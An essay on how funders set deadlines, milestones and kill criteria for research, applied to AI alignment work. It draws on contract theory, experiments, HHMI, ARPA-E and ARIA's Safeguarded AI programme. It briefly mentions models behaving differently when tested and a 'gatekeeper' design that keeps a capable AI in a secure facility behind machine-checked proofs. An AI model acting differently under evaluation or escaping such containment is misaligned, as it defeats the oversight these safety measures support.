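So far the manager has been able to examine the research, but in some projects only the researchers know how it is going. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, worked out the best contract for a project that needs two breakthroughs, where everyone can see the second but only the researcher can see the first. The funder pays the running costs. While the researcher works on the project, breakthroughs arrive at random but at a constant average rate. The researcher can instead divert the money, for instance to a pet project the grant does not cover, and then no breakthrough arrives.

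They begin with a project that needs one visible breakthrough. The best contract has a fixed deadline and a reward that shrinks as time passes. The length of the deadline is:

T = (1/λ) × ln((λΠ − c)/φ)

Here λ is the expected number of breakthroughs per year of work, Π is what success is worth to the funder, c is the yearly cost, and φ is the yearly benefit the researcher gets from diverting the money. As φ approaches zero, the time allowed before the deadline grows without limit. In this model the project is always worth continuing, and the funder sets a deadline only because guaranteeing funding for longer makes it more expensive to keep the researcher working.

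A single deadline works badly when a project needs two breakthroughs. When little time remains, halving it halves what a researcher can gain by diverting the money, but cuts the chance of making both breakthroughs to about a quarter of what it was. A researcher who is still waiting for the first breakthrough will therefore give up at some point and spend the rest of the money on something else. A firm deadline for the first breakthrough would not help, because the researcher could falsely claim to have made it.

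Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline. The funder guarantees support until a certain date and needs no progress reports before then. On that date, the funder asks whether the researcher has made the first breakthrough. If so, the researcher gets a short, fixed period to finish. If not, the project goes on probation, and the funder may end it at random at any moment, with the same probability each month. A researcher who reports a breakthrough during probation gets the same fixed period to finish.

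Suppose each breakthrough takes a year of work on average, the project costs $1 million a year, and success is worth $10 million to the funder. Suppose also that the researcher would gain $500,000 by diverting a year's funding. By Green and Taylor's formulas, the soft deadline comes after about 35 months, and a researcher who reports progress then has about 16 months to finish. During probation, the chance of termination is about 6% a month, so a project without a breakthrough would last another 16 months on average.

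The two periods are equal so that a researcher with no breakthrough gains nothing by claiming one. Lying would let them divert the money for 16 months, but they could expect to divert it for just as long on probation. A researcher who has made the breakthrough prefers a guaranteed 16 months, which is probably enough time to finish, over the risk of sudden termination on probation.

They also find that the funder does better if reporting progress takes the researcher a little effort. The effort makes a false claim less attractive, and a researcher who finishes before the soft deadline never has to report. The funder also gains from making the first stage moderately harder than the second.

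Several assumptions in Green and Taylor's model fit alignment poorly. The model assumes everyone knows from the start that the project is good, whereas an alignment funder mostly wants to find out whether an agenda is any good. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* treats a milestone as a cheaper way to learn about a project's quality before deciding whether to stop. Green and Taylor also assume that everyone can see when a project finally succeeds, but nobody could see in the same way that a method will control a far more capable system. In a preparadigmatic field, even the researcher may not know whether a result is a breakthrough. When neither side can see the first breakthrough, Green and Taylor find that a single fixed deadline is best.

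The funder must also keep its word and sometimes end a project it believes in. In a later model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, where projects can suffer setbacks, the sponsor also uses a lottery to decide whether to cancel or extend a project. A sponsor that cannot commit to the lottery gives the contractor more time. A public agency would probably do the same, because it would have trouble defending a decision to cancel research by lot.

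A manager can still use the reasoning behind the soft deadline. If admitting a lack of progress ends the grant, the team has a strong incentive to report progress even if there is none, and the manager learns nothing by asking. A team is more likely to answer honestly if it can admit it is stuck and still keep its funding for a while, on less secure terms.

### A research team's own stopping rule

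In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now connects each project to a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and to a "proxy task", an experiment on present models with an objective result. For example, if the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when people test them, the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers should ask whether success at the task would make them believe they were closer to the North Star, and choose another task if it would not.

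Some of the team's projects start without a task. The researchers follow their curiosity for a period they set in advance, typically two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that could show whether their idea is right. The task can be as simple as predicting how a particular change to a model will affect it. If they find no such task, they should move on. They may extend the period once, again with a fixed limit, and the team recommends discussing the decision with somebody outside the project. This is close to a kill criterion, because the work should end if the researchers can't find a testable consequence of their idea.

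One project the team supervised compared a model trained to reason with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. The researchers guessed that the ordinary model could already reconsider but did not do so at the right times. They tested this by having the ordinary model write the answers while the reasoning model only signalled when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Lakatos would have counted this as a successful new prediction.

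Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, finds such tasks useful at the end of a project but not much help during it. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two before they found a pattern inside the model that corresponded to it. Only then could they ask testable questions, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to jailbreak. A two-week limit with one two-week extension might have ended the project before they found the pattern. The DeepMind team accepts the example but thinks that Lindsey's group can reasonably use looser limits because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. If so, its projects start with a higher chance of success, and a failure at a noisy gate has to be more informative to justify stopping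 them.

Other critics fear that the rule excludes the most important discoveries. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their work would change the world. David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, gives the example of Galileo, who impressed the Venetian Senate by using his telescope to spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. However, Galileo needed only about a week in January 1610 to work out that the moons were orbiting the planet, so he would have met a two-week limit. His case is a better argument for letting researchers choose their questions than for letting them explore indefinitely. After a reader objected, Bau added that Galileo was pursuing a major question of his time, whether Copernicus was right.

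The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the greatest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it, though its members disagree about how much. But the team expects researchers to do too much of it anyway because they enjoy it. It also points out that researchers can drop an approach after two weeks and keep working on the same problem. It would allow more time for work such as designing new kinds of network, where each experiment takes longer.

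Researchers also disagree about which results should count. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends trying to understand networks fully and maintains that this research has good measures of its own. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest of them, so a gate that used them would stop all the work. On weaker measures, Gao sees clear progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. A newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models trained specially to be easy to interpret. The DeepMind team would want to see what such a circuit lets people do. But *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard will gradually replace understanding as the goal, since a method can improve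 a score without explaining anything.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a task that might satisfy both sides. Researchers train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity, with the information compressed into a short list of concepts that people can read. A funder could score the predictions at a gate, but would have to check separately that people understood the concepts, because the assistant might predict well from a list that means little to them.

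When the two-week rule leads to a wrong decision, DeepMind's researchers lose only two weeks of work. They keep their salaries and turn to one of many other ideas, so they can reasonably act on weak evidence and have little reason to exaggerate their progress. If a funder applied the same rule to a university team that depends on one grant, a failed exploration could end the project and the jobs of the people working on it.

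## What the threat of termination does to exploratory research

The noisy-gate calculation estimated how often a gate would lead to the wrong decision about a team's research, assuming the gate didn't affect what the team worked on. But a team that knows a gate is coming may change its research. If missing a milestone could end the team's only grant, the team has a reason to use a method it already knows, even when an untried one might work much better. Manso (2011) modelled this choice in *Motivating Innovation* and concluded that a funder who wants exploration should tolerate early failure and reward late success.

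### A known method and an untried one

In Manso's model, a researcher works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the researcher can use a known method, try a new one or shirk. In his example, the known method succeeds 50% of the time and shirking succeeds 25% of the time. The new method's chance of success is unknown, but it is expected to be 30% at first, 70% after one success and about 13% after one failure. The sensible way to explore is to try the new method in the first period, then keep it if it succeeds and return to the known method if it fails.

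Suppose each period is a year. With these figures, exploring isn't worthwhile over two years. The researcher expects 0.30 successes in the first year and (0.30 × 0.70) + (0.70 × 0.50) = 0.56 in the second, a total of 0.86, compared with 1 from the known method. But in every later year the explorer expects 0.56 successes, compared with 0.50 for someone who never explored, so exploring is worthwhile if the work lasts at least five years. Over ten years it yields 5.34 expected successes, compared with 5.

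If a gate ends the project when the first year fails, a team that explores at once has a 30% chance of surviving and can expect 0.30 + (0.30 × 9 × 0.70) = 2.19 successes over the ten years. A team that always uses the known method can expect 0.50 + (0.50 × 9 × 0.50) = 2.75, so the gate reverses the ranking of the two strategies. Using the known method until the gate and exploring afterwards is better still, at about 2.9 successes, so a single gate may merely delay exploration, provided no second gate follows. These figures count only one team's successes, and a funder who stops that team can fund another.

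Manso finds that a funder who wants to encourage exploration should pay nothing extra for success in the first period, because that would favour the known method, but should pay well for later success. Sometimes the funder should even reward early failure. In his example, a researcher fails in the first period 70% of the time with the new method and 50% of the time with the known one. Two successes in a row are slightly less likely with the new method (21%) than with the known one (25%). An early failure is therefore better evidence of exploration than two successes. The late reward is still necessary because a researcher who shirks also tends to fail.

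The funder also has to commit in advance. With Manso's figures, a series of one-period contracts can induce exploration only if the new method takes less than about 28% as much effort as the known one. A staged grant resembles such a series if the funder decides whether to fund each stage purely by the results of the one before.

According to Manso, the threat of termination can sometimes help exploration because it discourages shirking. If researchers find the new method much harder work than the known one, they are tempted to fall back on the known one, and the threat increases that temptation. If they enjoy exploring, the main risk is that they do too little work of any kind, and the threat can reduce that risk. Some alignment researchers probably enjoy exploring, which is one reason for the two-week rule at Google DeepMind.

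Reviews are useful in the model because researchers can only abandon a failed method if they learn that it has failed. A funder could therefore review a project often but rarely threaten to end it, though it may have trouble convincing the team that it will tolerate failure. Manso describes a group at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. Its target failure rate was 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The group's leader explained that the group was still trying to win the bank's acceptance and would not get it if too many experiments failed.

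### An experiment with a lemonade stand

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory on volunteers who ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Each round, they chose a location, recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager recommended a strategy for selling in the business district, and this strategy worked fairly well. The best strategy was to sell at the school, but participants who moved there had to make at least two other large changes before they earned as much as they would have with the recommended strategy.

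The groups differed only in how the researchers paid them. The table gives the share of location choices outside the business district in the first ten rounds, and the share of participants who ended at the school.

| Payment | Participants | Away from business district, rounds 1–10 | At the school in round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
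| Half of profits from rounds 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are too low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with $2.50 for anyone whose game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The threat of termination cut the share of participants who found the school from 80% to 45%, although only 18% of the threatened group lost their stands. The round 20 figures exclude those who did. A small payment on termination reversed much of the drop, but this effect is less certain. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and compared the locations chosen by the end of round 10, the difference between the termination groups with and without the payment could easily have been due to chance.

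People on a fixed wage could also fail without penalty, but they explored less systematically. Only 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the later rounds.

Ederer and Manso note that the effect of the termination threat depends crucially on the threshold, which they set so that participants could pass by following the old manager's advice. If no familiar strategy could have passed, the threat would have given participants a reason to explore. A funder of alignment research can therefore ask whether a team could reach a given milestone with methods it already has. If a team could raise a benchmark score by a few points through further tuning, a gate based on that gain would favour tuning over exploration.

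The game lasted about an hour, and profit was a perfect measure of success because it was exactly what the experimenters wanted. The best payment scheme based pay on profit in the second half. An alignment funder can copy the tolerance for early failure more easily than the reward for late success, because even after five years nobody may be able to tell whether a method would control a far more capable system. Without a late result to reward, the funder offers something closer to the game's fixed wage. The fixed wage still did better than paying for performance from the start, though the difference was only marginally significant.

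### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grants

The best evidence from working scientists comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studied 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) had appointed as investigators between 1993 and 1995. HHMI typically appoints people for five years, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. If it does not renew an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years. The comparison group was 393 winners of early-career prizes, who depended mainly on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). These grants fund a defined project for three to five years and, according to MIT News, stop immediately if they are not renewed.

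In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed three projects to the NIH, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not obtained strong results in time. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. His case shows that a determined researcher can explore despite a strict gate, but it doesn't show how many others avoided such risks, or took them and lost their grants.

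To make the groups comparable, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso dropped scientists with no close counterpart and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI investigators. They estimate that an appointment led to 39% more papers and almost twice as many papers among the most cited 1%. HHMI investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their least cited work before the appointment. The subjects of their papers also changed more, as one would expect if they were exploring.

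The study cannot isolate the effect of a milder threat of termination. HHMI investigators also had more money, more freedom to change topics, and better feedback. They did not publish more papers per dollar. HHMI's judges may also have been good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out anyway. But the investigators' higher failure rate is hard to explain if HHMI merely picked the most talented people.

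HHMI did have gates. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. ARPA-E had cancelled about 11% of the projects that were no longer running. An HHMI term usually lasted five years and an ARPA-E project two or three, so the annual rates were fairly similar. HHMI was tolerant mainly in that it judged researchers late and gave those it dropped time to find other funding.

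Exploration took years to produce better results. The two groups' results were similar for about three years after the appointments, and HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who compared the groups at month 18 would have seen no benefit from the extra freedom.

Much alignment research should need less patience than the biology HHMI funds. Experiments on existing models are quicker than experiments on mice, and Wen and colleagues' AI agents tested many ideas within days. In such work, a funder could tolerate early failure for a few months at little cost. Agent foundations is probably at least as slow as biology, because a definition may prove useful only after others have built on it. HHMI could also choose scientists who had already published important papers independently, which few alignment researchers have done.

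### Strict gates in product development

*Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (Sethi and Iqbal, 2008) studied stage gates more directly, surveying 120 new-product projects that had used them. Projects that repeatedly faced strict, objective criteria were less flexible. Inflexible projects more often failed to learn during development, which hurt the sales of novel products. Letting projects pass reviews conditionally did not reduce the harm.

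This survey cannot establish that the gates caused the problems, because companies may judge projects more strictly when they already have doubts about them. It also measured success in a market, which is a poor guide to the value of safety research that no customer would pay for. Its finding that inflexibility led to more failures to learn in companies with fast-changing technology probably does apply to alignment. A milestone for a test of deception can become obsolete within a year if new models recognise the test, and a team that must still meet it will spend months on a result nobody needs.

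Robert Cooper, who originated the Stage-Gate process, now gives more weight to learning. Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, argue that AI has shortened development cycles so much that companies should use their decision systems to learn as fast as possible, not to make perfect investment decisions. A manager applying this to an alignment project would ask at each gate what the team has learned since the last review, as well as whether it met its target.

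### What ARPA-E does after a missed milestone

The evidence in favour of gates comes mainly from ARPA-E, where managers adjusted projects far more often than they stopped them. According to the National Academies' *ARPA-E’s Internal Operations*, the average award was $2.3 million, and the average project was given an extra $0.2 million and half a year. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. When a team missed a milestone, the manager tried to find out why, and might change the target, move the date or drop the milestone. Managers might also make later milestones harder if a team was meeting its milestones easily.

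ARPA-E managers rated every project each quarter as green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed a go/no-go milestone and might not recover. About 39% of projects were red at least once, and managers let roughly seven in ten of these continue. A red project that continued into the next quarter had a 34% chance of a better rating that quarter. Stopping every project at its first red rating would have ended more than three times as many projects as ARPA-E did, including some that recovered.

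Some of these recoveries may be less impressive than they look, because the managers who gave the ratings could also change the milestones. Still, a team at ARPA-E could reasonably expect a second chance, which is much closer to Manso's tolerance for early failure than to the strict reviews that Tether introduced at DARPA.

It is harder to say whether the gates improved the research. Goldstein and Kearney found that projects whose budgets or timelines had been cut produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Managers may have correctly identified weak projects, but the cuts may also have disrupted the work. Goldstein and Kearney think active management can make public research more productive when the funder also takes large risks at the start. They had no comparable ARPA-E projects without gates, so they could not measure how many teams had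 chosen a safer method in order to pass.

Funders can also be too slow to stop projects. Venture capitalists pay start-ups in stages too, and Isin Guler found in a 2007 study that they often failed to stop poor investments. Manso suggests one reason is that the partners who decide receive a share of the profits. This share works like an option, so they can gain from keeping a doubtful company alive after it would be efficient to close it. He thinks this may have a benefit, since founders who expect such patience have less reason to play safe. If he is right, a funder's reluctance to stop projects cannot be judged only by the money wasted on failing ones, because it may also have encouraged some of the successful ones to try something new.

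### Exploration by the programme manager

Azoulay and colleagues answer Manso in their account of the ARPA model. They accept that taking authority away from researchers might be expected to hinder exploration, but argue that in this model the programme manager does much of the exploring. The manager looks for a neglected direction, chooses several uncertain projects and accepts that some will fail. Each team can then follow a fairly definite plan. Suppose a manager funds ten teams, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, so the manager can expect nine failures and still probably have a success.

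ARPA-E's managers do seem to take such risks. In a 2024 working paper, Goldstein and Kearney found that they tended to choose proposals on which expert reviewers disagreed, and that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance. The finding suggests that the risky choices did little harm. It is weaker evidence that they paid off, because the value of the agency's best projects may take much longer to become clear.

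The reply is harder for a manager to put into practice in alignment than in energy. The 65% chance of at least one success in the example assumes that the ten projects are independent. If they all rest on one assumption with a 10% chance of being true, the chance of any success cannot exceed 10%, however many teams the manager funds. A manager of battery research can choose different chemistries and judge them all by cost. An alignment manager who wants the same variety has to fund schools that disagree about what the problem is, probably including some that the manager thinks are mistaken. The freedom to overrule reviewers makes this possible, but it also makes it easy to fund ten projects that all share the manager's own view.

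The manager must also judge failures fairly. Without a paradigm, it is hard to tell a weak team from a bad plan, and a manager who helped design the plan has an interest in blaming the team. An outside reviewer from another school of thought could help, even without a vote on the funding, by explaining why the plan might have failed no matter how well the team carried it out.

Managers face deadlines too, and an ARPA-E manager may have only about 18 months to see results from a programme after designing it. By Manso's reasoning, a manager who wants a success before leaving will prefer directions that produce one quickly. To avoid this, the agency would have to judge managers partly by whether their bets were sensible when they made them, which is again harder without shared standards.

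Because programme managers serve such short terms, 70% of the ARPA-E projects that the National Academies examined changed managers at least once. The committee found no sign that this had harmed the projects. But a battery programme has a cost target that everyone understands, whereas a new manager of an alignment programme may have a different idea of what the research is for, and may not feel bound by a predecessor's assurance that an early failure would be acceptable. A team will discount such an assurance if it expects the manager who gave it to leave before the gate. The agency could make the assurance credible by specifying in the grant agreement how long a team may explore before a negative result can end its funding, and how many months of pay its researchers would receive if the funding ended that way.

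## What happened in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme changed both its manager and its aims within two years of starting in mid-2024. ARIA had published how it would judge each part of the programme and when it would make the main funding decisions. But it made two of the largest decisions before the scheduled reviews, for reasons that had little to do with the funded teams' performance.

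### The gatekeeper plan

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, designed the programme and managed it until 2026. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he argued that tests give little assurance about a powerful AI system, because its users will put it in situations that nobody tried. To be 95% confident that the chance of an accident is below 1 in 10,000 per use, engineers would have to run about 30,000 tests without an accident, and the result would hold only for situations like those tested.

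Dalrymple proposed proving a limit on the risk instead. Experts and AI assistants would first write a mathematical model of whatever the AI would control, such as an electricity grid, and then a safety specification. One of his example specifications required less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI would harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A more capable AI system, kept in a secure environment, would help produce a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller met the specification under every starting condition in the model. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and engineers would use only controllers with valid proofs. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

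Because a machine checks the proof, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an outside summary of this kind of research, notes that the approach avoids one open problem in alignment, how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. It still requires solving another, how to describe the world in formal terms. If the model of the grid leaves out a way people could be harmed, a valid proof will not protect them from it.

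Besides making grids safer, Dalrymple hoped to change how superhuman AI was used. He thought the most powerful developers might agree to use it only inside such systems if the approach could reduce the risk from rogue AI to an acceptable level within 15 years and still earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would. The programme had to overcome three objections from sceptics, who said that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training AI to meet such a specification would not be competitive, and that industry would not use the result.

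### How ARIA planned to judge each part

Dalrymple's plan gave each part of the programme its own test, and only some of the tests involved numbers.

| Part | What it would produce | How ARIA would judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A formal language for models, specifications and proofs | Mostly by whether teams built on one another's work, partly by subjective review |
| Software | A working version of the language, with a proof checker | Against requirements drawn up with the theory teams |
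| Interfaces | Tools for experts to write and check models | Reviews by users across the programme |
| Machine learning | AI that helps write models, finds proofs and trains controllers | Benchmarks built by the application teams |
| Applications | Verified AI for a particular industry | Comparison with existing methods, and whether an organisation used it |

ARIA began with theory because most of the plan depended on it. ARIA had planned to start applications last, but moved them to second after critics said it should find out early what industry needed. The application teams would also write the benchmarks for machine learning, so the people developing the AI would not be scoring their own work.

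ARIA's theory call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered up to £3.5 million for the first year. Each team had to state a problem formally, name its own criteria for success and estimate when it could settle the question. A criterion might be proving three properties of a mathematical construction. ARIA told applicants that it was not mainly looking for particular technical performance figures. Applicants also had to explain how the work differed from what they would have done without ARIA's money, which gave the programme manager a rough baseline.

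Dalrymple did not expect the first choice of problem to last. He thought it might make sense for a team to switch problems every quarter or even every month, after discussing it with him and probably with the other teams. A theorist who found the original question badly posed could therefore say so without missing a milestone.

ARIA planned to survey all the teams confidentially twice a year to find out whose work mattered. ARIA would ask whether others were using a team's results, whether the team was using theirs, how well it collaborated, and whether people outside the programme were excited about its work. ARIA described the answers as an approximation of each team's "Shapley value", a game-theory measure that divides the value of a joint result among those who produced it.

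A contributor's Shapley value is the average of what they add across every order in which the contributors could arrive. Suppose one team's language is worth 2 to the programme by itself, another team's proof checker is worth nothing without a language, and together they are worth 10. If the language comes first, it adds 2 and the checker adds 8. If the checker comes first, it adds 0 and the language adds 10. The averages are 6 for the language and 4 for the checker, so the checker's team gets credit for work that would be useless alone. A survey cannot measure these amounts, but it can show which results other people need.

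The survey had two weaknesses as a basis for a gate. ARIA planned to decide on a second phase of theory funding in March 2025, roughly six months after the first contracts. Few teams could have built much on one another's results by then. The teams were also rating likely competitors, because they would all have to reapply, alongside newcomers, for an estimated £1.9 million.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 18 theory projects, of which 11 are active and seven are closed, but ARIA does not say whether each closed project failed a review, finished as planned or chose not to reapply. Some of the active projects may have joined in the second phase. The closed projects include Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", one of the listed projects closest to agent foundations. Another project far from practical use, David Corfield's "Philosophical Applied Category Theory", is still active, so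 the list does not show that ARIA favoured practical work.

### An £18 million award with self-chosen measures

ARIA set aside £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, for one organisation to do all the machine-learning research. It divided the selection into two phases. In the first, announced in April 2025 (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2025), up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA warned from the start that it might then fund none of them.

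The second phase was open to everyone. ARIA's June call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required the winner to be a UK non-profit with strong security and a board committed to the public interest, because the technology could be dangerous if it leaked. Applicants also had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award.

ARIA asked applicants to propose their own quantitative metrics for each of four objectives: modelling the world, reasoning coherently about the model, verifying safety and training controllers. Applicants had to establish a baseline for each metric using tools that were already available to anyone, then forecast how their own work and general improvements in AI would change it over two years. They could list many research directions, since ARIA expected them to drop most of these as they learned what worked.

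The manager could have used these forecasts to estimate what the award was likely to add. Suppose existing tools can verify 20% of a set of controllers. An applicant predicts that general progress will raise this to 40% by the end of 2027, and that £18 million of research will raise it to 80%. The award buys 40 percentage points, at £450,000 each. If general progress is instead on course for 75%, the same award buys only five points, at £3.6 million each, even if the team delivers everything it promised.

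### The cancellation

ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, had found the same in its measurements. Dalrymple was responding to a trend across the last four or five models, and now expected many of the abilities the award was meant to develop to appear soon without it.

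Dalrymple mentioned to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that ARIA would more likely than not choose no winner. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible so close to the deadline, but quickly agreed. The two then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who approved the decision at once. The call for proposals set a deadline of 1 October, so ARIA probably decided around then, some weeks before the interview appeared.

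Dalrymple had changed his forecast of what AI would be able to do without the £18 million award, which made even a good proposal worth less. He did not blame the quality of the applicants. Milestones did not affect the decision, because nobody had received the money and there was no research to review.

The circumstances also made stopping unusually easy. Adner and Levinthal argued that companies struggle to abandon research because the team's own work keeps changing what the project is worth, and because no deadline forces a decision. Here, the main evidence came from models that the applicants did not control, the application deadline forced a decision, and no team's jobs depended on the next payment. ARIA had in effect paid up to £1 million for an option on an £18 million project, and did not use it. This is good evidence that a funder can decline to start a second stage, but little evidence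 about whether ARIA could stop a team halfway through one.

The cancellation still had consequences beyond the first £1 million. Applicants had spent months preparing proposals of up to 50 pages and finding outside funders. Other parts of the programme also depended on the winner, which was supposed to approve the software's requirements in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in 2027. In 2026, ARIA still listed how to maintain the software after the programme ends as an open question.

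### A second phase of applications that never began

According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working on the application part of the programme. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. ARIA planned to narrow this work to two to four application areas in July 2026, and the chosen teams were to deliver a working product or a real pilot by the end of 2027.

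This down-selection did not take place because ARIA cancelled the second phase early in 2026, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA let the first-phase projects finish as scheduled and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. Again, it dropped a future stage without ending a project that was under way.

ARIA explained that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do both useful and dangerous work. ARIA originally planned to keep such AI in a secure facility and release only the verified controllers it produced, as a safer alternative to letting the public use the AI directly. If companies are already selling access to equally capable models, the facility no longer contains the danger.

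This hypothesis was about how companies would behave, which was not one of the three objections the programme had set out to answer, and none of the application teams could have tested it. Its failure removed only part of the case for the applications, because a verified controller for a grid or a supply chain could still be valuable when powerful AI is widely available. Dalrymple had expected each successful application to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. ARIA therefore had a reason to change its priorities, but had not learned that gatekeepers would fail.

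A kill criterion could have covered this case. In 2024, ARIA could have written that it would reconsider the applications if companies made models above a certain level of ability generally available. Outsiders could then have checked whether the condition had been met, and applicants would have known that a second phase depended on it.

### A new manager and a new target

In 2026 Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann replaced him as programme manager. ARIA said she had effectively been running the programme with him, so the teams did not have to start again with someone new. An October copy of ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, still listed her as manager. By late November the page listed no manager and included no explanation.

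Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. AI agents can write software much faster than people can check it, so the programme would use AI to prove that software and other systems behave correctly. ARIA moved the £18 million from machine learning to the programme's open-source tools. It had originally set aside £14.2 million for the software and interfaces, according to *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. Ammann attributed the new direction to AI progressing faster than expected and a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers becoming less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient.

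The first application was cybersecurity, for which ARIA had a precedent in HACMS, a DARPA programme on software for military vehicles. Its teams mathematically proved that important components, such as the small operating-system core seL4, met their specifications. Attackers hired to break into the finished vehicles, including a manned helicopter, could not defeat the verified parts. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* notes that Kathleen Fisher led HACMS before she became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Her arrival may have encouraged the change but did not start it, since Dalrymple had already suggested a verified firewall as the programme's main demonstration in November 2025.

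HACMS also shows why ARIA thought AI was necessary. ARIA's cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), estimated that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took 27 person-years, or about 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, four people could verify roughly 160 lines in six weeks.

### Eight-week sprints

ARIA gives each team six weeks to build and verify a piece of software. A red team, which can watch the work throughout, then spends a week trying to break the software and writes a report. In the eighth week, the builders study the report and choose their next target, which ARIA must approve. There is time for about seven of these eight-week sprints before the programme ends in November 2027.

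The sprints are a way to revise milestones often, but are much looser than stage gates. The red team has a service contract with payments tied to the sprints, while the builders receive research grants. ARIA's description of the sprints includes no go/no-go decision for the builders. A team whose software breaks in the first sprint is supposed to learn from the report and choose a better target for the second. This is close to Manso's advice to review often and tolerate early failure.

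ARIA lists nine things it will consider when judging a project. A proof checker can settle part of one, which covers the strength of the formal claim and whether a machine can check it. The red team provides evidence on another, how well the system survives attack. The others require judgement, including whether the specification is complete, whether the threats are realistic, whether AI allowed the team to do more than it could have without it, and whether anyone is likely to adopt the result. ARIA sets no numerical threshold for any of the nine and states that technical success alone is not enough.

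The red team can catch errors that a proof checker cannot, such as a firewall specification that doesn't forbid one kind of message it should. But one week is a short time to find such an error, so a system that survives has passed a fairly weak test. ARIA had planned for the red team to work with three to five building teams at once. If most of the projects ARIA eventually funded are building teams, the red team will have even less time for each.

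ARIA funded eight projects with £22 million, more than the £20 million it had announced. These range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. By late November 2026 the programme page described the projects' aims but gave no results from the red team. The first sprint was due to finish only in late October, so the lack of results is not a sign of failure. ARIA has scheduled an interim milestone and a workshop after the third sprint, which would be around February 2027. It is still accepting proposals, although according to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, it may make no awards in a given round.

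### The baseline kept moving

The progress that led ARIA to cancel the machine-learning award has continued and now also affects the cybersecurity projects. When ARIA published the call in May 2026, it cited a 2025 benchmark in which Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues asked ordinary AI models to write programs and prove that the programs met a specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny but only 27% in Lean.

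Ammann gave another example of the pace of AI progress: Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics tools on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. That was ordinary programming, not proof, but ARIA expected AI to help verify dramatically larger systems too. It chose short sprints so that it could keep adjusting the targets to what had become possible. It also expected teams to use computing power much more effectively as the projects went on, and allowed for an average of up to £200,000 of computing per team in each sprint.

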